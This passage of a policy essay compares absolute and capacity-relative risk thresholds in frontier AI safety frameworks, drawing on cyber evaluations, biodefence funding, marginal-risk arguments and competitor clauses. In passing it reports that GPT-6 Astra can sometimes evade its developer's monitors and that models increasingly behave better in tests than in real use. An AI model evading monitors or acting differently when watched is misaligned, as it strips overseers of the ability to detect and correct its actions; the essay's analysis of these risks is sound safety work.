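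Anthropic gave both reasons for restricting Mythos Preview. About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. This gave the makers of important software a head start before other companies built similar models. But in May, Anthropic cited the first reason for not releasing the model to everyone, saying that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It promised to release models in this class generally once it had better safeguards, and did not mention any need for the backlog to fall to a certain level. In October it moved to three tiers of access for security professionals, which included a newer Mythos model.

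OpenAI moved faster with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved the protections needed to stop criminals from misusing the model and the model from taking unauthorised actions.

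In one set of tests with prompts designed to get round its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the rest. It concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

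The need to give defenders time affected who could use Astra's full cyber capabilities more than it affected when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to these capabilities, and planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes some of the filters from general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red offers models with special training for security work. In a test of advanced security requests, the Red model completed 95%, while the general model with Blue access completed 2%.

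On the day it released Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a narrowing "defender's window" and says the goal is to fix flaws faster, not only to find more of them. That is the right goal, given the backlog. But OpenAI expected defenders to use the money over the following six months, so most of the help would arrive after the release. If OpenAI had made the release depend on defenders' capacity, it would presumably have waited for at least some of the results.

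Neither company published what patching rate or backlog would have changed its release decision. Both treated response capacity as something to improve, but based their decisions mainly on tests of the model and its safeguards. This is understandable, since a company controls its own filters but can't make a volunteer write a patch. But it means the best data anyone has on response capacity played no formal part in the year's most prominent release decisions.

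The defenders may have little time to patch. AISI reported in July that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the frontier in cyber capabilities than in 2025, when they had been 6 to 10 months behind. It cautioned that the narrower gap might not hold for the most recent advances. But even a ten-month lag would be far shorter than the four years it would take to clear the November backlog at the current rate.

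### AISI's network test

On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of these models on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network and expected it to remain difficult for much longer.

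Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. Its software lacked patches from September onwards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum because a larger budget or human guidance could help the models do better.

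The result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating and is strong evidence about capability. It is much weaker evidence about harm, because the test left out the people who would normally respond. Patching alone could not have stopped the attack once it was under way, because even a two-week patch is far too slow against a 15-hour attack. The outcome would then depend on how quickly a security team could detect the intruder and shut them out. AISI could measure this by running the same test with a team defending the network. If the team usually needed 30 hours, the attacker would usually win, but if it needed five, the same model would be much less dangerous to that company. The test would give an estimate of R in hours, alongside the estimate in patches per week.

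### Why other risks are harder to measure

The capacity to patch software is unusually easy to measure. Maintainers deal with new flaws every day, so their ordinary work shows how much they can handle before any disaster happens. A defender can also safely attack a copy of a network and repeat the test as often as necessary. A single patch can protect every computer that installs it.

Biological defence has few of these advantages. Officials can count ventilators and doses of medicine, and hospitals can rehearse, but nobody can release a new pathogen to see how a country copes. New pathogens are also rare, so nobody can observe a weekly rate of vaccine development. A vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, and then people have to agree to take it. AI might speed up some of these stages, but the patching figures don't measure how much.

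Response capacity is even harder to measure for loss of control, because developers may not be able to count the unauthorised actions that need a response. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to, so the monitors may catch fewer unauthorised actions than occur. Independent researchers can examine the same software code and find flaws that the first team missed, but few outsiders can examine everything an AI system does inside the company that built it. Neither f nor p would therefore be reliable.

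## What each choice does to capability thresholds

Even if officials could measure every country's capacity exactly, a developer would still have to decide whose capacity to use. That decision can move a capability threshold by a generation of models or remove it.

### Three models and three countries

Suppose a developer plans three generations of a model. Without extra safeguards, the first could help attackers send 400 people to hospital, the second 4,000 and the third 40,000. The attackers could strike any one of three countries. Small can treat 500 of these patients, Middle 5,000 and Large 50,000. The absolute limit, H*, is 10,000 patients, and k is 1. The table gives H / R for each case, with the ratios that trigger the capacity-relative rule in bold.

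| Model | Patients | Small | Middle | Large | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | Does not trigger |
| Second | 4,000 | **8** | 0.8 | 0.08 | Does not trigger |
| Third | 40,000 | **80** | **8** | 0.8 | Triggers |

The absolute rule triggers only at the third generation, so the developer could release the second-generation model without extra safeguards, although an attack on Small would leave 3,500 people without treatment. The capacity-relative rule triggers at the second generation for Small and at the third for Middle. It never triggers for Large, even though 40,000 people there would need hospital care.

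If one in ten treated patients dies and half of the untreated ones do, as in the gas attack, the second model could kill 1,800 people in Small and the third could kill 4,000 in Large. The capacity-relative rule would trigger only for the smaller death toll. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the UK's National Risk Register classes any event that kills more than 1,000 people as catastrophic, so both death tolls would qualify. A rule that ignores 4,000 deaths because the hospitals coped is hard to defend, which is one reason to consider combining the two tests.

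But setting an absolute limit also means choosing a reference society. A limit of 10,000 patients gives the same results as a capacity-relative rule based on an imaginary country that can treat exactly 10,000, twice as many as Middle can. The absolute rule in effect applies that country's threshold to everyone.

The results also depend on k. If a cautious rule-maker lowered it from 1 to 0.8, the three ratios of 0.8 in the table would trigger the rule, and each country's threshold would come one generation earlier.

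### Whose capacity should count

A developer usually releases the same model in many countries, so it needs one threshold for all of them. The next table compares four possible reference societies. In this example, Small has 1 million people, Middle has 10 million, Large has 100 million, and the developer is based in Large.

| Reference society | Capacity | H / R, second model | H / R, third model | First model to trigger the rule |
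|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest country | 500 | 8 | 80 | Second |
| Developer's home country | 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.8 | None |
| Population-weighted average | 45,500 | 0.09 | 0.88 | None |
| World as a whole | 55,500 | 0.07 | 0.72 | None |

The threshold could be set for the weakest country, Small. Attackers can choose where to strike, and a threshold strict enough for Small also protects everyone else. But 110 million people in Middle and Large would then have to accept restrictions on the second model, although their own hospitals could handle the attack.

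This option also has no natural minimum size for the reference society, so the rule-maker would have to set one. Otherwise, an island that could treat only 40 patients would trigger the rule at the first generation, and a village with no clinic would trigger it for almost any model. All three countries can treat 500 patients per million people, so Small is the weakest only because it is small. If Large split into ten equal countries, each could treat 5,000 patients and would trigger the rule at the third generation, even though no hospital had changed. Borders should count for something, since a government can't order its neighbours to take its patients, but the rule would partly measure how territory is divided into countries.

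**The developer's home country.** A developer probably knows most about the hospitals and cyber-defences of its own country. It also has to obey that country's laws, and the government has a particular duty to its residents. But this choice gives people very unequal protection. The third model would need no extra safeguards, even though an attack on Small would produce 80 times as many patients as its hospitals could treat. A developer based in Small would have to restrict the second model, but this would do little to protect Small if attackers could use an unrestricted model from Large. Companies would also have a reason to move to well-defended countries.

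**A population-weighted average.** The main attraction of this average is that it gives each person equal weight. However, 90% of the people in the example live in Large, so the average capacity is close to Large's and the rule never triggers. Averaging the three countries' ratios instead of their capacities gives 2.2 for the third model, which does trigger the rule. Neither calculation is obviously preferable.

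A more informative figure would be the share of people who live in countries that couldn't cope. It is about 1% for the second model and 10% for the third. A regulator could set a limit on this share, but any limit above 1% would leave Small unprotected against the second model.

**The world as a whole.** Countries share some capacity. A software patch written in one country protects everyone who installs it, and laboratories around the world would work on a vaccine in a pandemic. But Large's spare hospital beds help Small only if patients can reach them in time. If attackers used the third model against all three countries at once, there would be 120,000 patients for 55,500 places, so the rule would trigger even if the countries shared everything perfectly.

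The best choice therefore depends on the threat. For an attack in one place, the capacity of the weakest country above a minimum size seems the most defensible measure, because the attackers choose the target. World capacity makes more sense for work that benefits everyone at once, such as writing a patch, but not for installing the patch.

A developer could instead set a threshold for each country and release the second model in Middle and Large but not in Small. This would make access unequal without protecting Small from users elsewhere. Small's hospitals and software engineers would also go without a tool that might have helped them defend themselves.

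Access to the most capable models is already unequal, as it was for Astra's full cyber capabilities, although developers mostly decide who gets it by how far they trust the user. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" as a possible safeguard, on the basis that the people who receive the model will not use it to cause severe harm. This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, but a small country may have few organisations that a foreign company knows well enough to trust. A low threshold also affects people who have access. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

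### When capacity changes

A capacity-relative threshold rises as defences improve. Suppose Middle trains more doctors and builds more wards until it can treat 45,000 patients. Its ratio for the third model falls from 8 to 0.89. A developer that uses Middle as its reference society could then release the model without the extra safeguards. This is the right result, because Middle's preparations have made the model less dangerous there. But if Middle later closes wards and its capacity drops to 20,000, the ratio rises to 2, and the developer should restore the safeguards.

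In this example, harm grows tenfold with each generation. The effect of a change in capacity is therefore:

**Shift in the threshold, in generations = log₁₀ (new capacity / old capacity)**

Increasing capacity tenfold delays the threshold by one generation, and doubling it by only 0.3. If the developer releases one generation a year, a country that doubles its hospital capacity gains about 110 days. Real models may not become more dangerous this quickly or steadily, but when they do, extra capacity can delay the threshold only briefly unless capacity also grows very fast. For the same reason, moderate errors in measuring capacity move the threshold by only a fraction of a generation, though that can still determine whether a particular model crosses it.

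Developers may raise a threshold more readily than they lower it, because raising it lets them sell a more capable model or spend less on safeguards, while lowering it means restricting customers who are used to working without restrictions. Improvements in defences are also easier to notice than decay. A government will announce a new hospital but may say nothing when its stocks of antidote expire. And a developer can't take back an open-weight model when defences get worse after its release.

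A threshold that rises but never falls reflects the best defences a country has ever had. In the example, the developer would still assume that Middle could treat 45,000 patients, and an attack using the third model would leave 20,000 people untreated.

No company has yet used a formal capacity-relative threshold, so there is no direct evidence of this behaviour. Anthropic's policy history is suggestive but mixed. In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to copy itself and adapt without human help would lead to further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. In February 2026, according to GovAI, it dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher and kept a higher one for models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. But it had also added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, including one for models that could help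 moderately resourced states develop weapons. Anthropic attributed its changes mainly to a better understanding of the threats and problems with definitions, not to changes in society's defences.

According to GovAI's account, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold under Anthropic's earlier policy could have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A developer would have a similar reason not to admit that a country's defences had weakened. One remedy would be to return every raised threshold to its old level after, say, a year, unless the developer could produce fresh evidence that the defences still worked.

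### What "hardened" means in a cyber threshold

OpenAI's cyber thresholds already depend on how well systems are defended. A model can reach the High level by automating entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting new flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A system is hardened when its owners have closed off the usual ways in, and what counts as hardened changes over time. Suppose a model can break into most systems that experts consider hardened in 2026. If the owners have fixed those weaknesses by 2028 and the same model can't get past the new protections, it may no longer meet the Critical threshold.

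The tests of Astra reflected the defences of their time. In expert-led assessments, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the flaws in an older test during training, OpenAI also built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the new test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported.

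Better hardening reduces H and leaves R unchanged, because it doesn't help victims recover. The word "hardened" also makes well-defended organisations the reference society, which is almost the opposite of choosing the weakest country. A model that could break into every poorly protected clinic in Small, but into no hardened system, would not reach the Critical level. It might still reach the High level, because OpenAI has a separate test for automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

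OpenAI also doesn't give a date or a list of protections for "hardened". If a later model falls below the threshold, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the model is weaker or the targets are better protected. The coming revision of the framework, announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), would be a good place to specify the protections and the date.

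Society's capacity to respond also affects release decisions informally. The Frontier Model Forum says that when developers judge whether a model is safe to release or train further, they consider "societal resilience" along with the model's capabilities and safeguards. Without a stated measure of resilience, outsiders can't check whether a developer has given it too much weight.

### How marginal risk differs

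A capacity-relative threshold is easy to confuse with marginal risk, because both compare harm with something else. The capacity-relative rule divides the harm by what a society can handle. Marginal risk is what a model adds to a baseline, such as existing tools or rival models. Leaving likelihood aside:

**Marginal harm = harm possible with the model − harm possible under the baseline**

Suppose attackers could already hospitalize 3,900 people with existing tools. The second model raises this to 4,000, so its marginal harm is only 100 patients, but Small would still have eight times as many patients as it could treat. It would be reasonable for the developer to say that its model had changed little, and for Small's health minister to reply that the country was still in serious danger.

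A capacity-relative rule should count the total load in H, or else subtract the capacity already in use from R. Suppose attacks that use older tools already fill 450 of Small's 500 hospital places, and a new model adds 100 patients. If H counts only the added patients, H / R is 0.2 and the rule doesn't trigger, even though there are now 550 patients for 500 places.

There are good reasons to consider marginal risk as well. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds very little risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Restricting such a model would inconvenience its users without stopping many attackers. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. But they want limits set as absolute amounts, not percentages, because a 5% rise in heart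 attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The main difficulty is choosing the baseline, because the same model could look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 and harmless compared with a rival's model from last month. Some thresholds use a fixed baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High threshold compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. Other possible baselines change as new models are released. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* includes a company's own previous model as one option, and Ziosi and colleagues add competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether their baseline included existing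 AI models.

### The clauses on competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
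- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The last condition alone would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards substantially. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempted misuse and a careless rival's block 50%. OpenAI could reduce its block rate to 51% and still be more protective than the rival. Much therefore depends on the first condition, which OpenAI itself assesses. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its own safeguards and didn't cite a rival's weaker ones.

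Anthropic's clause has become broader over time. GovAI reports that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead commits to a lower level of safeguards from the start and promises stronger ones if its competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

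Version 3.4 also sets conditions for using marginal risk to justify going ahead. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

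Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks "in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Readers could then see the total risk as well as the amount Anthropic's models add. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to put a number on either.

Other developers make similar comparisons. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for letting the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

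### How total risk can grow unnoticed

Suppose a rule lets each new model increase the possible harm by 20% over the most dangerous model already available. The first model could send 400 people to hospital. After 18 more releases, the figure passes 10,000, although the rule allowed every release. If five developers each released four models a year, this would take about 11 months.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If no model could exceed the original 400 patients by more than 20%, the limit would stay at 480, and the second of those releases, at 576, would exceed it. A capacity-relative threshold for Small would stop the same release because Small can treat only 500 people. Both rules work because neither limit rises when somebody releases a more dangerous model.

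*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially. It objects especially to developers who justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies may get a false sense of safety if they measure themselves against one another.

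Some comparisons with existing technology avoid this effect. Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system, such as a railway, must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, so the standard can rise but not fall. The danger comes from allowing each new system to be slightly worse, or letting the least careful company define what is normal.

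Safety standards can also fall suddenly. GovAI describes how one company abandoning its safeguards could lead many others to weaken theirs at the same time. It also argues that matching a careless rival can increase the total risk. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and causes five serious accidents per million, while a careful one has 100 million users and causes one per million. Together they cause 150 accidents. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match, the total rises to 550.

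*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects more bluntly, calling the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems. It imagines a badly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would think better of that laboratory because others were just as careless. The post also argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total.

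A reply to the post disputes this using an example with three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96%, so that developer's marginal contribution is only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The arithmetic is right, but when risks are independent, a developer can call its contribution negligible only if the others are already very likely to cause a disaster. If each developer had a 1% chance instead, stopping one would reduce the total risk by about a third.

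Misuse is different because the risks are not independent. An attacker whom one company refuses can try another's model, so one careful company may prevent few attacks even when the total risk is fairly low. This is the best case for marginal analysis, but it depends on the other model being as capable and as easy to misuse.

### The argument from collective action

Developers reply that a fixed standard can backfire if only one company keeps to it. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone for this reason, and adds that a careful company that fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that companies may be unable to sustain a fixed standard unless the rest of the industry adopts one.

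GovAI agrees the problem is real and thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. But it thinks dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It adds that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

The argument also depends on predictions about competitors, which are easy to get wrong, convenient to exaggerate, and can be self-fulfilling. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

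Even if the argument is correct, it justifies changing how a developer responds to a risk, not how it measures the risk. In the example, the third model could send 40,000 people to hospital whether or not a rival has released a similar one. The rival's release may make withholding the model less effective, but it doesn't give Small any more hospital beds. A developer could therefore keep its threshold unchanged, report that the model has crossed it, and argue separately that releasing the model is still the better option.

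Competition could also raise standards. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay its own models until it can. If just one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily to delay a release.

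## What each choice does to mitigation

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer can add safeguards to it, and governments, hospitals and companies can improve their own defences. An absolute threshold, like a capacity-relative one, can account for any defence that lowers the harm, because total harm (H) falls when fewer people get hurt.

The two rules treat spare capacity differently, which helps people only after they are hurt. Suppose Country B is considering two ways to prepare for the gas attack. It could make chemical suppliers check their customers, which would leave the attackers with 40% of the gas and cut patients from 2,000 to 800. Or it could buy 1,700 ventilators and train people to run them. The table uses the same death rates as before, with H* set at 1,000 patients and k at 1.

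| Measure | H | R | H / R | Deaths | Absolute rule | Capacity-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 840 | Triggers | Triggers |
| Checks on customers | 800 | 400 | 2 | 240 | Does not trigger | Triggers |
| More ventilators | 2,000 | 2,100 | 0.95 | 200 | Triggers | Does not trigger |
| Both | 800 | 2,100 | 0.38 | 80 | Does not trigger | Does not trigger |

The checks satisfy only the absolute rule and the ventilators satisfy only the capacity-relative one, although the ventilators save slightly more lives. A developer could bring its model back below the capacity-relative threshold by paying for ventilators, without changing the model. It would get no credit for them under the absolute rule unless the limit counted only deaths, which ventilators prevent.

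### Where society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing whether it exists or how widely it has spread. The paper divides the path from a model to its harm into five steps, and people can intervene just before each one. The table applies these steps to the gas attack.

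| Step | What happens | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer creates a capability | Change what the model can do | Leave chemical-weapons knowledge out of the training data |
| Diffusion | Users get access to it | Restrict access | Release the model in stages, with filters |
| Use | Somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm | Avoidance | Suppliers check their customers |
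| Initial harm | The use leads to a harmful event | Defence | Gas alarms and masks |
| Impact | The event leads to further losses | Remedy | Ventilators and antidotes |

Frontier safety frameworks deal mainly with the first two steps, and adaptation covers the other three. In Bernardi and colleagues' example, a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), and keep false documents on its servers so that the stolen files are less useful (remedy).

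Avoidance and defence reduce total harm (H) or make an attack less likely, so they can count under either rule. Remedies mostly increase society's capacity to respond (R). The choice of rule therefore matters most for remedies.

Societies do adapt to new dangers, but often slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. They propose a cycle for adapting to AI more deliberately:

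1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Find possible responses and compare their costs and benefits.
3. Put the best ones into practice, measure whether they work, and start again.

They use "resilience" to mean the ability to keep repeating this cycle, which is close to what disaster researchers call adaptive capacity. In B, the government might learn that a new model makes nerve agents easier to produce, compare antidotes with ventilators, buy the antidotes, and test in an exercise how quickly they reach patients. If each cycle takes B three years and a more dangerous model appears every year, B will always be preparing for an old model.

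### The time available to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner explains that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but matching what an older model could do gets cheaper over time. At first only a few companies can offer a dangerous capability, and some years later it may run on a laptop. The period in between, called the adaptation buffer, is the time available to prepare.

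Trying to stop the spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that real nuclear controls have taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bombs depend on a scarce physical material.

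Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Developers can delay the open release of new capabilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting them, so that work on defences starts sooner. Either way, the defences have to be ready before the buffer ends:

**Time taken to start + time taken to build and test the defences ≤ length of the buffer**

In July 2025, for example, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme to help others build defences. The programme gives approved organisations access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for work such as detecting outbreaks early and preparing for pandemics.

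That is a gap of ten months. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If the lag in biology was a full year, the buffer would have ended in July 2026, leaving the programme about two months to produce working defences.

The buffer's true end date is uncertain, because benchmarks of general ability may be a poor guide to whether a model can help make weapons, and a developer can leave dangerous material out of an open model's training data. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it tried retraining them for harmful purposes and reported that the retrained models still did not reach the High level. The buffer may also have started earlier than July 2025. Toner dates it from around the time of OpenAI's earlier product Deep Research,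 which the company described as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Other people were also working on biological defences throughout those ten months. But the example still shows how easily a late start can use up most of a buffer.

Toner acknowledges that the strategy might fail. For example, a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Toner also limits the argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

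### What governments and companies are doing

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts defences by what they do. Some, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, resist a shock. Others, such as contact tracing or isolating infected parts of a computer network, absorb it. Stockpiled medicines and offline backups help people recover, and better rules and incentives help them adapt before the next shock.

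Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. For most measures, there is little evidence of how well they work against harm from AI, and much of the case for them comes from other kinds of disaster. Those disasters also show that a failure in one part of a response can undermine the rest. After Hurricane Sandy, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

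Spending on AI resilience has grown from a low base. By early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues explain that resilience is underfunded because it benefits everyone a little, so no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for it.

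In October 2026, the UK government announced a new laboratory to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share consists of computing credits, model access and technical support, not cash. The announcement named no director, site or start date. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber-defenders also includes subsidised access to its own tools. Credits and model access may be exactly what researchers need to analyse data, but hospitals can't use them to hire nurses.

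OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) goes further on testing than most pledges do. It proposes testing AI tools in preparedness exercises with "clear measures of whether readiness improves", and judging OpenAI's work by results such as earlier warnings and more effective treatments. If OpenAI publishes those measurements, they could help fill the gap in the evidence. The plan doesn't yet set targets, such as how many days sooner a city should detect an outbreak.

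China already has a general system for emergencies that it could apply to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases, which run from preparing for it to rebuilding afterwards. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in September a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose specific measures for each phase:

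| Phase | Examples of measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds with planned safeguards; sharing information on threats |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities; watching for suspicious queries |
| Response and rescue | Restricting access to a dangerous model; alerting the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigating what failed without assigning blame; rehearsing past incidents |

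They put frontier safety frameworks in the first two phases, and say they care more about preventing fires than about building fire escapes. Almost all their measures reduce H or the likelihood of an attack. China has used the same system for epidemics and natural disasters, so it presumably has plans for hospitals too, but none of the measures listed for AI would increase hospital capacity. The main response measure, restricting access to the model, works only while the developer or a cloud company controls the model. This is a serious limitation for China, whose developers are leading suppliers of open-weight models.

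### The argument for crediting resilience

It is one thing to say that societies should build these defences and another to say that a developer should be able to count them towards its threshold, and so release a more capable model than it otherwise could. Bernardi and colleagues come close to the second claim when they say that a society that adapts could enjoy more of the benefits of dual-use AI without unacceptable risk. The argument for it has three premises:

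- Resilience reduces the harm from an attack.
- It protects people from every model, including those without safeguards.
- Outsiders can verify that it exists.

Resilience usually reduces harm, as the fall in cyclone deaths in Bangladesh suggests. But some defensive research also helps attackers. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can help people exploit them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

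Giving credit for resilience creates a further problem, even when the resilience works. With 400 ventilators and k set at 1, the capacity-relative rule allows B's developer to release a model that could send almost 400 people to hospital, about 40 of whom would die. With 2,100 ventilators, it allows almost 2,100 patients and about 210 deaths. If the developer uses the whole allowance, a successful attack could kill more people than before B bought the ventilators. B's residents may still be better off if the more capable model brings large benefits, but they will not be safer. A regulator could give credit for only half of the new capacity, which would set the limit at 1,250 patients and keep 850 ventilators in reserve.

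The strongest premise is that response capacity also helps against attacks that use models without safeguards. A ventilator works whichever model the attackers used, and even if they used none. Safeguards don't cover every model, because people can remove them from open-weight models or stolen closed ones, and some developers release models without them.

However, the same fact makes it hard to credit resilience to any one developer. Suppose two companies each have a model that could help attackers send 1,500 people to hospital in B. Each company divides 1,500 by B's 2,100 ventilators, gets 0.71, and releases its model. If attackers use both models in the same week, there will be 3,000 patients, and 900 of them will have no ventilator, because both companies counted the same machines. A regulator would have to set some capacity aside for ordinary emergencies, such as a bad winter for flu,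 and divide the rest between the companies.

**Can outsiders verify it?** They can verify parts of it, such as the number of ventilators and how many software flaws have patches. None of the national indices estimates R accurately enough for this purpose. Gandhi and colleagues note that their framework describes a society at one point in time, although its resilience keeps changing, and that they often struggled to find recent data, even for Australia. Safeguards are also hard to verify. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in tests than after release. But a developer can run thousands of tests on a filter before releasing a model, while a country can hold only a few large emergency exercises a year.

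The premises strongly support building resilience. But they support crediting developers for it only where someone has tested a specific defence against a specific kind of attack and no other developer is relying on the same capacity.

### Who pays and who bears the risk

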